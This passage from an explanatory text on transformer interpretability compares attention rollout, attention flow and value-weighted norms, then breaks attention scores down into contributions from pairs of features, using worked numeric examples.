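| Rollout, 90 per cent from the residual stream | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Flow, half from the residual stream | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The flows add up to more than 1 because the method calculates each token's maximum separately, and two tokens may use the same pipe.

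Mondal and Jagtap report that attention rollout and attention flow both agree better with a model's predictions than raw attention does. They describe rollout's results as sharper and flow's as showing broader patterns of influence. They also write that rollout ignores skip connections, which carry the residual stream past each layer. This is true when rollout only multiplies the attention maps together, but not when it first averages each map with the identity matrix.

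Even that version has to assume how much the residual stream contributes. The usual assumption is one half, but a layer's output may be much shorter or longer than the vector it is added to. If the residual stream contributed 90 per cent in the example, position 1's share would fall from 0.41 to 0.09 with the same attention weights.

Rollout and flow also use the weights without the values. In the bracket example with uniform attention, the four matched brackets have 4/7 of the weight in the second layer, and both methods would treat that weight as a contribution even though the brackets' values cancel. Both methods also leave out the MLPs, as Pascual and colleagues point out about Abnar and Zuidema's method. An MLP can strengthen, remove or transform a head's output, so even a correct estimate of how attention mixes the tokens may not match their influence on the model's output.

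### Weighting attention by the size of the values

*Order in the Court* (2021), a study of disagreement between explanation methods, mentions a correction by Kobayashi and colleagues that takes account of the size of the vectors a head passes on. The value-weighted norm for an attended position is

attention weight × length of the vector after the OV circuit

Suppose the second-layer head in the example has OV vectors of lengths 12, 1 and 0.5 for the three positions. With attention weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the weighted vectors have lengths 1.2, 0.1 and 0.4. Position 1 contributes the longest vector despite its small weight, and position 3 contributes much less than one would expect from the attention map.

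Norms could also help with the copying models. A head is less likely to matter if its output is very short compared with the vector already in the residual stream. This would be a useful first check, although a short output can still have a large effect if it points in a direction that later layers are sensitive to.

The length of a vector doesn't indicate what the vector does. A head that performs copy suppression can produce an output just as long as that of a head that copies. Norms also miss cancellation between positions. In the earlier example, each matched bracket has a vector of nonzero length, but the pair contributes nothing. Because the calculation starts from the vectors a head receives, it doesn't by itself trace their contents back to the original tokens.

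### Why a head attends where it does

Rollout, flow and norms all take the attention weights as given. Explaining the weights themselves requires explaining the scores from the QK circuit. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic worked on this problem by tracing attention through interactions between features, which are directions in a model's vectors that represent properties such as a colour or a position in a list.

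The approach is possible because an attention score is a product of two vectors. Suppose the vector x at the querying position is a sum of features fᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and the vector y at the attended position is a sum of features gⱼ with strengths bⱼ. Leaving aside normalisation and position encoding, the score is

xᵀMy = Σ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢᵀMgⱼ)

where M combines the query and key matrices and includes the division by √d. The sum runs over every pair of features, so each pair's term is its contribution to the score.

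The output head in Tang and colleagues' model illustrates this, using invented numbers. One feature in the querying vector represents that the model is starting its output, and another that it needs the colour at position 3. Blue is at position 3 and red is at position 1.

| Feature in the query | Feature at the attended position | Blue's score | Red's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| starting the output | is a colour | 1 | 1 |
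| needs position 3 | is at position 3 | 4 | – |
| needs position 3 | is at position 1 | – | 0 |
| Total | | 5 | 1 |

If these are the only two candidates, blue gets a weight of about 0.98. The first pair of features adds 1 to both scores, so the match at position 3 accounts for the whole difference. The attention map would show only the 0.98, which could equally result from a preference for blue.

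A pair of features that contributes heavily to an attention score may explain little if it contributes equally to every candidate. A full explanation of an attention weight also has to cover the candidates that received little attention.

The result also depends on the quality of the features. A researcher usually has to estimate them with a separate model, and any part of the vector that the features leave out can still affect the score. If one estimated feature combines two properties, the table will combine their effects too. A researcher can test the account by changing a feature in the original model and checking whether the head's attention changes as predicted.

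Explaining the score does not explain the OV circuit or where the feature for position 3 came from. If an earlier head supplied that feature, the researcher has to explain that head's attention in the same way, then continue back through the layers to the original tokens.
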